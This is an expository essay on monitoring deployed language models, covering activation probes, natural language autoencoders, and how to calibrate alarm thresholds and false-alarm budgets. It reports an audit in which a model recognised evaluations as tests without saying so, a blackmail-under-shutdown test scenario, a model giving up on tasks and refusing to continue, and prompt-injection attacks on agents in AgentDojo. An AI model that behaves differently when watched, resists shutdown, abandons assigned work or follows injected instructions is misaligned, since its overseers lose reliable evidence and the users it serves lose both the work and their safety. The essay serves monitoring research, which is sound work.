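When a statistic shifts, it makes sense to check for routine causes before reading transcripts. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists several places where a shift can start: the prompts, the model, the document retrieval system, the tools, user feedback, and the refusal policy. Change logs record the dates of many such changes.

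Changes in flags can also come from the servers. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), engineers can train a probe on prompts at one batch size (the number of requests a server processes together) and numerical precision, then deploy it at another. This can cause problems when the model writes an answer, because a tiny numerical difference can change which token it chooses, and the rest of the text then follows a different path. A flag on an answer can therefore appear or disappear because an engineer changed the batch size. These differences should partly cancel out over many thousands of messages, so I think the servers are a more likely explanation for a single odd transcript than for a doubled flag rate.

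Automated traffic can easily double a measured rate. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and finds large spikes in daily conversations late in the dataset. The paper's main analysis drops data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. It also excludes 677,000 conversations from 3,099 network addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. An analyst who counted flags per message over the whole dataset could have mistaken traffic from a few scripts for a change in how people use chatbots.

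If none of this explains the anomaly, somebody has to read transcripts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, separates automated detection from an analysis stage in which people investigate subgroups and annotate outputs. An analyst who reads only this month's highest-scoring transcripts will find something they have in common, but last month's may share it. She needs random samples from before and after the change, including messages the monitor didn't flag, and ideally she shouldn't know which month each transcript came from.

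Cases where a probe and a text classifier disagree are worth examining first, because at least one of them must be wrong if both are meant to detect the same thing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example, though from test questions rather than live traffic. Researchers asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. Probes scored the emotions represented in its activations, and a language model judged the emotions expressed in its text. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, so the judge's scores accounted for at most about 21% of the variation in the probes' scores.

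On one answer, activations for depression were two standard deviations above their mean, while the judge rated the expressed emotion at 1.2 out of 10. The researchers found that such mismatches clustered in answers where the model described an emotion without expressing it. They also checked for signs that the model was hiding distress by looking at sparse-autoencoder features related to faking and concealment. Those features fired, but around phrases such as "performing contentment", so they didn't obviously reflect anything beyond the literal text.

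A hypothesis that still seems plausible after someone has read the transcript needs a test that could prove it wrong. The usual test is to change one thing in a copy of the transcript, rerun the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Natural language autoencoders

Sometimes an analyst has a strange transcript and no hypothesis at all. She can't train a probe, because she doesn't know what it should detect. Natural language autoencoders are useful here because they describe an activation in ordinary English without needing a question first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

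- The verbalizer takes one activation h and writes a description z.
- The reconstructor takes only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(z).

Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text. They trained the verbalizer to turn the final activation of each snippet into its summary, and the reconstructor to turn the summary back into the activation. Then they trained both modules together, using reinforcement learning for the verbalizer and ordinary regression for the reconstructor. The verbalizer received a higher reward for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, and an added penalty helped keep the descriptions readable.

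The measure of success was the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

The most complete diagnosis in the paper concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such transcript, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language the model was about to use well before the switch, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages at all.

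This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language, which it might do if someone had translated the prompts in its training data into English but not the answers. The researchers looked for such data and found it. This strongly supports the explanation, but the decisive test would be to remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the switching stops.

#### Unspoken test awareness

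In an audit before Opus 4.6's release, not on live traffic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and generated a description for each token. If a grading model found test awareness in any of the 50 descriptions, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

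The measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, a count repeated in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text. One evaluation tests whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. In one transcript, the model declined and didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

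The researchers used real usage only as a comparison. It included random traffic from users who had agreed to its use in training, traffic flagged as harmful, and internal transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code. The method flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% isn't clearly above the noise.

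Experiments support the overall finding better than the 5% line does. When the researchers steered the model's activations towards test awareness, the measured rate rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they steered away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested. The percentages are still useful only for comparison, because the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary and a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model's written output explicitly showed, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage that mentioned it.

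#### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. According to The Decoder, claims about general topics are right about 64% of the time, and specific quotes or numbers only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. They checked these rules only on claims about the text, where the answer is known, and nobody can check claims about what the model believes in the same way.

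*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why the descriptions contain invented claims. Training rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another, and a description can do this while getting facts wrong. In 40 conversations, a scoring model matched true descriptions to their activations 95% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. It did equally well on descriptions with one claim made false. When true descriptions were compared directly with fluent ones containing one, two or four false claims, the true ones scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, against 50% by chance.

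Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a different reward in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Their Flow-NLA models the whole range of activations that fit a description, whereas the original method predicts a single one. They report that, on three families of open models, this limits the growth of invented claims during training while keeping the descriptions about as useful.

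The compute required also limits how a company can use these descriptions on live traffic. Each is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 200-token message at one layer means generating about 100,000 tokens. A company could do this for a few sampled transcripts, but hardly for all of them. Even then, the descriptions would mostly provide leads to investigate. The Decoder reports that, without access to a deliberately mistrained model's training data, auditing agents with this tool found the root cause of the model's behaviour in 12% of runs, while agents with other tools almost never did.

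### Diagnoses from live traffic

A limited search found no published case in which a company used model activations to notice an anomaly in its users' traffic, then traced it to a cause. Companies may do this privately. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal traffic may include such cases, but the published accounts don't separate what the probes contributed from the rest of the monitoring.

The closest examples are only partial. The Mythos Preview card reports the emotions that the model displayed in deployment, but Anthropic measured them with Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, and with language models that read the text, not with activation statistics. Anthropic found negative emotion in 1–2% of cases, almost always when the model was failing at a task. Several users inside the company also reported that the model had given up on tasks and refused to continue, which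 the monitoring hadn't detected. An activation statistic might have detected this, but nobody has shown that it would.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) reports drift detection in a production service with hundreds of millions of users. The method detects drift from structured summaries of the traffic, not from activations. The drift detector in *SHIFT-JEV* uses activations, but in a research setting.

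This gap matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", though this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. If those effects grow, test results will be a worse guide to what the model does for users, and companies will have a stronger reason to study live traffic.

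### Topic, cause and the information ceiling

Suppose a dashboard shows that activation along a "desperation" direction has been rising for a month. The model could be failing at more tasks, or more people could be writing sad fiction. *Emotion Probes*, a summary of the Mythos Preview findings, notes that these probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, not only the assistant, and mostly reflect the immediate context. Writing style can also mislead. An analyst can check for these effects by comparing conversations matched for topic, language and length. If the rise disappears, a change in the mix of traffic probably caused it.

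Even if the rise remains, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output to find out whether the direction causes anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. They took the description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and reconstructed an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activation at that one token, odd answers became much more common. A random vector had less effect. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

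A team that only observes has to run such experiments on copies of its users' conversations.

There is also a limit that no experiment can remove. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states it as an information ceiling. Let O be everything visible to an outside observer, A the activation and Y the property to detect. If the model is fixed and computes its activation from O alone, without any randomness, then A = f(O) and

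I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reveals about Y to someone who already has O. It is zero because anyone with O could compute A. Any rule h on the activation is also a rule h(f(O)) on the text, so the best possible text-based detector is at least as good as the best possible probe.

Activations can be valuable even though they add no information to the text, because the model has already done the computation. Similarly, the prime factors of a large number add no information to it, but finding them can take an enormous amount of work. The best possible text-based detector might have to run the monitored model itself. A probe can use the model's existing computation, so it needs far less computing than a separate classifier, and perhaps fewer training examples.

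The argument also depends on what O includes. A text classifier that reads only the user's message can lose to a probe because the activation also reflects the system prompt, earlier turns or tool results. A fair comparison gives the classifier all of that text. If the probe still wins, Gao accepts this as evidence that the probe predicts better than that classifier. The result doesn't show that the probe has access to privileged information or a hidden intention.

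Every activation anomaly has a counterpart in the text, although it may take a very good reader to find it. This is a reason to keep the transcripts, but keeping them creates a different problem.

### Stored activations are user data

Activations are computed from what people write, and much of that text can be recovered from them even after a company deletes its transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of activations reveal traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, when the model could infer them from the conversation. The descriptions also sometimes copy the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they quote 2.8 consecutive tokens verbatim on average, and 11.2 in a variant that reads the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens together.

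Raw activations also take up a lot of space. If each has 8,192 numbers of two bytes, the 16,000 activations of a 200-token message in an 80-layer model take up about 262 megabytes, while a single score takes a few bytes. Since activations add no information to the full text, a company that has to keep something for investigation could keep only the text for a short time and recompute the activations when needed. It would then have one sensitive record to protect instead of two. Recomputing the activations requires the same version of the model and another forward pass, and it won't reproduce every number exactly.

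A score reveals less than an activation but can do more harm to the person it concerns. A log entry that links an account to a high score for "cyberattack" is an accusation, and in the example with a 0.6% flag rate, five out of six such entries would be false. Analysts who sample flagged transcripts would mostly be reading the private conversations of innocent people. Removing names only partly protects users. WildChat replaces identities with hashed network addresses, which researchers can still use to link conversations that may come from the same person.

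Companies can reduce the exposure by keeping daily counts longer than individual scores and by deleting flagged transcripts once reviewers have labelled them. Detecting drift from structured summaries, as in the service with hundreds of millions of users, avoids handling the original text during monitoring. Using a model may still require some data retention. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Claude Fable 5. A team that notices an anomaly in week six would have no transcripts from before the change unless it had saved a comparison sample with its users' permission.

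## Setting an alarm threshold

Once a flag can block an answer or send a case to a reviewer, the operator has to fix the threshold in advance and know roughly how many harmless users it will affect. This requires held-out harmless data, often more than a probe's builders have collected.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Probability calibration means that a score matches how often the monitor is right, so 80% of the messages scoring 0.8 are targets. Threshold calibration means choosing a threshold on held-out harmless data so that the monitor flags at most a set share of harmless items, such as 1%.

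A monitor can have accurate probabilities without a calibrated threshold, or a calibrated threshold without accurate probabilities. If an engineer squares both the threshold and every score between 0 and 1, the monitor flags the same messages as before, but its scores stop being accurate probabilities. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, developed a general method for threshold calibration that only requires higher scores to mean more likely targets. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, point out that accurate probabilities give no guarantee about false alarms. If 80% of the messages scoring 0.8 are attacks, the other 20% are harmless, but these could make up one in ten of all harmless messages or one in a million.

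The blocking rule, p > B/(B + L), needs probability calibration because p is the probability that the flagged item is a target. An operator needs threshold calibration if she has promised to block at most one harmless conversation in 1,000, or if her reviewers can read only a limited number of flags a day. An analyst who only observes can add up calibrated probabilities to estimate the number of attacks in a day's traffic. She needs neither kind of calibration to follow a trend, as long as the error rates stay constant.

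Probability calibration is the more fragile of the two because it depends on the base rate. Suppose a probe gives accurate probabilities on a test set that is half attacks. A score of 0.8 means that attacks are four times as likely as harmless messages to get this score. In live traffic with one attack per 1,000 messages, the odds are 4 to 999, so a message with the same score has only about a 0.4% probability of being an attack. The false-positive rate doesn't change, because it is calculated only from harmless messages.

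The cut-off that minimises total errors depends on the proportion of targets in the data. In an example from *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a cut-off of 1.65 flags 5% of harmless items whatever that proportion is. When targets are twice as common as harmless items, the cut-off with the fewest errors drops to about 0.65 and flags 25.7% of the harmless ones. When attacks are rare, it rises instead. If harmless scores are normally distributed around 0 and attack scores around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and one message in 1,000 is an attack, the cut-off with the fewest errors is about 4.45, which catches only 0.7% of attacks. A company that trains a classifier for accuracy and keeps its default cut-off can therefore end up with a monitor that almost never fires.

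### Ten thousand flags for seventy attacks

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be a very good operating point for most published probes. Each day the monitor flags 70 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 144 is correct.

Reviewing every flag by hand, at three minutes each, would take about 500 hours a day. A team that can read 1,000 flags a day needs a monitor with a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only 7 harmless exchanges per million while still catching 70 attacks.

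A cascade achieves this with fewer resources. Suppose a second monitor reads the 10,070 flagged exchanges and confirms 1% of the harmless ones and 90% of the attacks. That leaves about 100 false flags and 63 correct ones, so 39% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If both react to the same words, many more false flags will remain.

Even the 0.1% rate is uncertain. *FARE* (2026), a study of how to verify image generators, considers a detector calibrated for a 0.1% rate on 10,000 items, with the tenth-highest score as the threshold. It calculates that the true rate lies between 0.048% and 0.171% in 95% of cases. The company in the example could therefore get anywhere from 4,800 to 17,100 false flags a day, even if it calibrated its detector correctly.

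### What one alarm is counted against

The false-positive rate in this example is per exchange. An operator who pauses agents cares more about the share of harmless tasks that are interrupted, and the monitor can have many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. Operators can count alarms per message, conversation, task or entire agent run, and the unit they choose is called the alarm unit.

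Suppose an agent makes ten requests to its model during a task, and the monitor flags 5% of harmless requests. If the ten chances are independent, a harmless task gets through without a flag with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The monitor therefore flags about 40% of harmless tasks. In general, with a rate p per request and n requests, the rate per task is

R = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With five requests the rate per task is 23%, and with twenty it is 64%.

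Real requests within a task are rarely independent, since they share a topic, a user and a system prompt. Without independence, Gao gives only bounds:

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

If a monitor raises a false alarm on a fraction p of requests and each task has n requests, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm is p when the same few tasks set off the monitor at every request, and np when no task gets more than one false alarm. With ten requests per task and a 5% false alarm rate per request, that share can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. More data on single requests won't narrow this range, so the operator needs data grouped by task.

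When requests are grouped by task, a monitor flags a task if any of its requests scores above the threshold, so only the task's highest score matters. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore represent each agent run by its highest score and calibrate on these maxima, which controls the rate per run however the scores within it depend on each other.

The calibration runs have to be as long as the real ones. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of harmless tasks when each task has ten requests. If the requests are independent, the rate per request is about 0.51%. When customers start giving the agent tasks with fifty similar requests, the same monitor and threshold will flag 23% of harmless tasks.

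The best unit for counting false alarms depends on what a flag does. If a flag blocks one answer, it is sensible to count per message. If it closes an account, the company should count per account over months of use. A larger unit also gives the monitor more chances to catch an attack, so a detection rate per message can't be compared directly with a false-alarm rate per task.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

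Suppose an operator has scores from 100 harmless tasks and will accept false alarms on 5% of such tasks. The obvious method is to choose a threshold that flags five of the 100. *AERIC* (2026), which describes a monitor that reads a model's hidden states to detect harmful dialogue, similarly picks the threshold that triggers most often while flagging at most 10% of safe prompts in the calibration data.

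Tong and colleagues tested the obvious method, fitting the threshold exactly to the sample, on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 items each, with about half the items harmless. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true false-positive rate within the 5% budget. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better. A sample of harmless items contains too few high scores about as often as too many, and when it contains too few, the fitted threshold is too low and flags too many harmless items.

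The remedy is to set the threshold somewhat higher than the sample suggests. In the strictest version, the operator takes the highest of m harmless scores as the threshold and flags only scores strictly above it. Let α be the budget, and let c be the unknown score that exactly a share α of all harmless units exceed. The threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below c, which requires all m calibration scores to lie below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the units are independent, the probability that all of them do is (1 − α)^m. The operator wants this to be at most some small δ:

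(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives m log(1 − α) ≤ log δ. Since log(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 10% budget needs at least 29 independent harmless units, a 5% budget needs 59, and a 1% budget needs 299. The 0.1% budget in the traffic example needs 2,995, and the 0.01% budget that would suit a small review team needs 29,956.

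An operator with more data than the minimum can use a lower threshold. She sorts the harmless scores from highest to lowest and takes the r-th as the threshold. It breaks the budget only if fewer than r of the m scores lie above c. The number above c follows a binomial distribution, so the condition is

P[Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1] ≤ δ

and she picks the largest r that satisfies it. Statisticians call the r-th highest score an order statistic, which gives the rule its name. With 100 harmless tasks and a 5% budget, the second-highest score qualifies, with a 3.7% chance of breaking the budget. The third-highest already has a 12% chance. The obvious method, which flags the top five, has a 62% chance.

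The rule flags only scores strictly above the threshold because of ties. Suppose a monitor rounds its scores to one decimal and 20 of the 100 harmless tasks share the top score of 0.9. Flagging scores of 0.9 or higher would include all 20 tasks, while flagging only scores above 0.9 would include none. Ties make the rule more conservative than necessary but don't invalidate it.

This caution reduces detection. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applied the rule to detectors that look for manufacturing defects in images. With 150 harmless images and a 10% budget, the main tests had average false-positive rates of only 4.8% to 6.8%. One detector had an AUROC of 0.974 and caught an average of 71% of small defects. Across three random divisions of the harmless images, its AUROC varied by about 0.006,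 while its detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. Reporting only the AUROC would have hidden how much the detection rate depended on a few calibration images.

### What the certificate assumes

The binomial calculation requires independent units. Ten paraphrases of one prompt, or ten attempts at one task, are much closer to one unit than to ten. A company with 5,000 harmless transcripts from 40 customers may have far fewer independent units if each customer's traffic is repetitive.

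The units must also come from the same distribution as the harmless traffic that the monitor will process. The Gemini probe from Kramár and colleagues flagged harmless cybersecurity questions far more often than ordinary prompts, so a certificate based on ordinary prompts would mislead a security company's customers about the probe's false-alarm rate. Tests on deliberately shifted inputs, covered in the next section, can reveal such gaps before deployment.

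A certificate for all traffic together doesn't cover each group within it. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of software that assesses surgical videos, certifies several risks separately, including one for each country and equipment vendor, and then uses a single threshold that satisfies all of them, so the software doesn't need to know which group a new video belongs to. However, each group needs its own minimum number of calibration videos, because with too few, no threshold passes the test for that group. A chatbot with ten languages and a 1% budget would need at least 2,990 harmless units, 299 for each language, instead of 299 in total.

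The operator must also freeze the probe before calibrating the threshold. Harmless items used to train the probe tend to get unusually low scores, so a threshold based on them would be too low. For this reason, the algorithm from Tong and colleagues holds back half of the harmless data from training.

Mislabelled data has the opposite effect. A real attack wrongly included in the harmless set probably gets one of the highest scores and pushes the threshold up, so the monitor misses more attacks even though the false-positive rate stays within its limit. When the threshold is the highest calibration score, a single such mistake can determine it, so someone should read the few highest-scoring items.

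Finally, the 95% applies across many calibration samples, so about one calibration in twenty can exceed the budget even when every assumption holds, and the calibration data can't show which one. In Deng's tests on a second set of images, one run with a 10% budget had a false-positive rate of 12.3%.

### When no threshold qualifies

With 40 harmless units and a 5% budget, even the highest score fails the test. The algorithm from Sadhuka and colleagues then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never flags anything. Gao calls this abstaining and warns against reporting the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

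Abstaining is right when a flag would trigger a block and the operator has promised a particular false-alarm rate, because she could only guess whether any finite threshold would meet it. But abstaining also lets every attack through. An operator with 40 units can still log the scores or send the highest ones to a reviewer, where a false alarm does less harm. She can also accept a higher false-alarm rate or collect more data.

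More data doesn't always help. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) calculates how many labelled events a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care would need to meet various risk budgets. On one data set, a 5% budget required 2,000 to 4,000 events, depending on how many candidate settings the researchers compared. For a 1% budget, one of the two configurations would fail at any sample size, because the model's risk was already above 1% at the lowest level of suppression that would still be useful. The hospital would then need a better model. An activation probe has the equivalent problem when its highest harmless scores overlap with most of the attack scores. With enough data, an operator can always certify a threshold above the overlap, but the monitor will catch very few attacks.

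### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* combines these requirements and applies them to activation monitors. Under its Operational Validity Contract, the builder of a monitor settles eight things before looking at test results. The last column shows Gao's choices for one of the four tests, which used AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in something an agent reads.

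| Field | What the builder has to state | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor should detect | The agent carries out the injected instruction |
| Observability | What a text-based monitor could see at the same moment | Everything visible up to the poisoned tool result |
| Identity | Which related items must stay together when splitting the data | All cases based on the same user task |
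| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | At the next request to the model, before the agent acts |
| Unit | What one alarm counts against | A security case, with ten attempts at it |
| Comparator | Which monitor the probe has to beat | Word statistics, tool information and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | Which data and rule set the threshold | The highest safe scores of 100 separate cases, with the order-statistic rule |
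| Cost | Delay, memory, review work and harm from intervening | The cost of reading activations, but not of reviewing or blocking |

If any field changes, the earlier result no longer applies, because the monitor is now a different one. For example, a false-positive rate for single attempts doesn't apply to an agent that may retry ten times.

The contract supports claims at three levels. The lowest, representation accessibility, requires only that a probe fixed in advance ranks new items well. Restricted predictive value also requires the activations to improve on a competitive monitor that reads the text available at the same moment. Alarm-policy validity further requires that a threshold locked on independent data stays within its budget on the test data and catches enough targets there. Gao set the minimum detection rate at 80% for both a 5% and a 10% budget. None of the levels establishes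 whether acting on the alarms does any good.

The four tests cover different targets. The first uses the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, a probe predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before it writes anything. The third uses AgentDojo with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. The fourth uses ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent works in the customer-management software SuiteCRM and the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail its task. The table gives the results for monitors that combine activations with text features.

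| Test | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: false positives / detected | 10% budget: false positives / detected | Highest claim reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% | Restricted predictive value |
| Future refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% | Restricted predictive value |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% | Representation accessibility |
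| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | Representation accessibility |

No monitor reached the third level, and the reasons differ. For high-stakes inputs, 69 calibration units are barely enough for a 5% budget, so the threshold had to be the highest harmless score. The monitor then flagged only 0.7% of harmless test inputs, and some of its missed detections are due to having so little calibration data. The activations still helped, since a monitor that used only word features detected 38% at the same budget, 26 percentage points less than the combined monitor (95% interval 15 to 43 points). At the 10% budget, the advantage shrank to 8 points, and the interval included zero.

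The refusal test had far more calibration data, so a shortage explains less of its result. Even when Gao used the ordinary 5% percentile of the harmless scores, without the safety margin, the activation monitor caught just 75% of refusals, because the harmless and target scores overlap too much at the top of the range. In the published data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. On the 762 new requests, detection was slightly lower, at 71% and 77%.

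#### The AgentDojo results

In the AgentDojo test, a case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any safe attempt in it, and as detected if it flags any unsafe attempt. One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. It also raised no false alarms, so no attempt in the test scored above the second-highest safe case in the calibration data. At the 10% budget, it caught 4 of the 38.

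This comparison makes the monitor look slightly worse than it is, because the AUROC is calculated over attempts and the detection rate over cases. But an operator who saw only the AUROC of 0.922 would have expected the alarm to work.

The main activation monitor, which read only the last token of the request, failed in a different way, by exceeding its false-alarm budget. At the 10% budget it flagged 14 of 75 safe cases (18.7%), and the text-only and combined monitors each flagged 15 (20%). The order-statistic rule had given an upper limit of 8.9% for the true rate, with 95% confidence. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%, so the distributions almost certainly differed. They differed even within a single benchmark, with the model, code and thresholds all frozen, and live traffic is likely to differ more from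 a calibration set.

At the 5% budget, every detected case came from the part of the benchmark that simulates the office chat tool Slack. Both of the text-only monitor's false alarms also came from there, so its false-positive rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall.

Gao then recalculated the results for fewer attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor detected 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt, compared with 5% with ten. More attempts give each safe case more chances to produce a high score, which pushes the threshold up. Detection also depended heavily on which attempt was chosen. With one attempt per case, the same monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94% across ten random seeds. The samples are small, but these results make it hard to trust any single detection rate from this benchmark.

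#### Twenty-three calibration units

The ST-WebAgentBench monitor had a decent AUROC but no usable threshold, because the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless units. The monitor read the activations before every browser action, so it produced many more than 23 scores, but actions within one task template are not independent.

The smallest budget that 23 units can support depends on the confidence level. At 95% confidence, it is 12.2%. Setting the threshold at the highest harmless score would have given 91% confidence of meeting the 10% budget, but only 69% for the 5% budget. An operator may well decide that 91% is enough for a monitor that only sends cases to a reviewer, but she has to decide this before seeing the data. Otherwise, she can always find a confidence level at which her threshold passes.

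#### Training for the threshold

If AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a low false-positive rate, builders might do better to train probes for that range directly. Gao tried this on the refusal data with an objective that ignores every false-positive rate above 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A separate attempt to do the same for the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Gao had already looked at the test results, so the improvement is only tentative evidence, but it is enough to show that a probe with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the false-positive budget where it will be used.

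#### How far the results reach

One researcher did the audit, and its agent tests are narrow. Both tests use one layer of a model with seven billion parameters, and AgentDojo involves a single type of attack. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe test cases for AgentDojo but got 38, and so labels the result as having insufficient support. The ST-WebAgentBench test also fell short, with 28 harmless test units instead of the planned 29. Gao chose the other two data sets after seeing earlier results on them. The 80% requirement is a project rule, and a monitor that detects 64% of attacks with little computation could be very valuable as the first stage of a cascade.

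Gao also didn't measure how much effort a review takes or how much harm a wrongful block does, so the four tests can't show whether using the monitor would be better than not using it. Every monitor failed, so the paper shows that the procedure can reject a weak claim but doesn't yet show that a good monitor can pass.

### Budgets that hold on average

The order-statistic rule is designed to give high confidence in one particular threshold. Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee and needs less data. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proved the general result, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied it to monitors that check an answer or a conversation step by step.

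For false alarms, the rule comes down to counting. Suppose a candidate threshold flags k of n harmless calibration sequences, where a sequence counts as flagged if any step in it triggers the monitor. The operator chooses the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next, unseen sequence as if it were a false alarm. This is done because, if the new sequence is harmless and exchangeable with the n calibration sequences, meaning that any order of the n + 1 sequences is equally likely, it is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it outscores all n calibration sequences is then at most 1/(n + 1).

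It follows that the rule can't certify a budget below 1/(n + 1), a limit that *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) also notes for its own use of the method, in translating English into formal logic. The minimum sample is much smaller than for the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence:

| Budget | Units for 95% confidence | Units for control on average | Chance that the true rate exceeds the budget with the smaller sample |
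|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 | 39% |
| 5% | 59 | 19 | 38% |
| 1% | 299 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 | 37% |

The last column shows the guarantee's main limitation. The guarantee holds only on average, over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn and over the next sequence. With Gao's 23 units, conformal risk control would have given a finite threshold for the 5% budget. The expected false-positive rate is 1/24, or 4.2%, which is within the budget. But there is a 31% chance that the actual threshold flags more than 5% of harmless units, and a 9% chance that it flags more than 10%.

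Whether this matters depends on how often the company recalibrates. If it runs hundreds of monitors or sets a new threshold every week, good and bad draws largely cancel out, so controlling the average is reasonable. But if it sets one threshold and uses it to block users for a year, a bad draw affects those users for the whole year. Schirmer and colleagues similarly suggest using a high-confidence version of their monitor, which they also test, when a single violation would be serious and there is enough calibration data.

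Conformal risk control also requires that the error never rise as the threshold goes up. The false-positive rate meets this condition, but the share of flags that are mistaken doesn't, because raising the threshold can remove more correct flags than false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the true error can be close to its maximum, whatever the budget. An operator therefore can't simply use the same rule to promise that at most half of her flags will be wrong.

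#### Tests on language models

Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitors on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful interactions. The scores came from separate models that check the text rather than from activation probes, but the thresholding works the same way for any score. Each method met its own guarantee for keeping false alarms within the budget. Detection depended on the quality of the score. A checker trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers in one collection, while the general safety classifier Llama Guard caught less than 80% of harmful conversations in the other.

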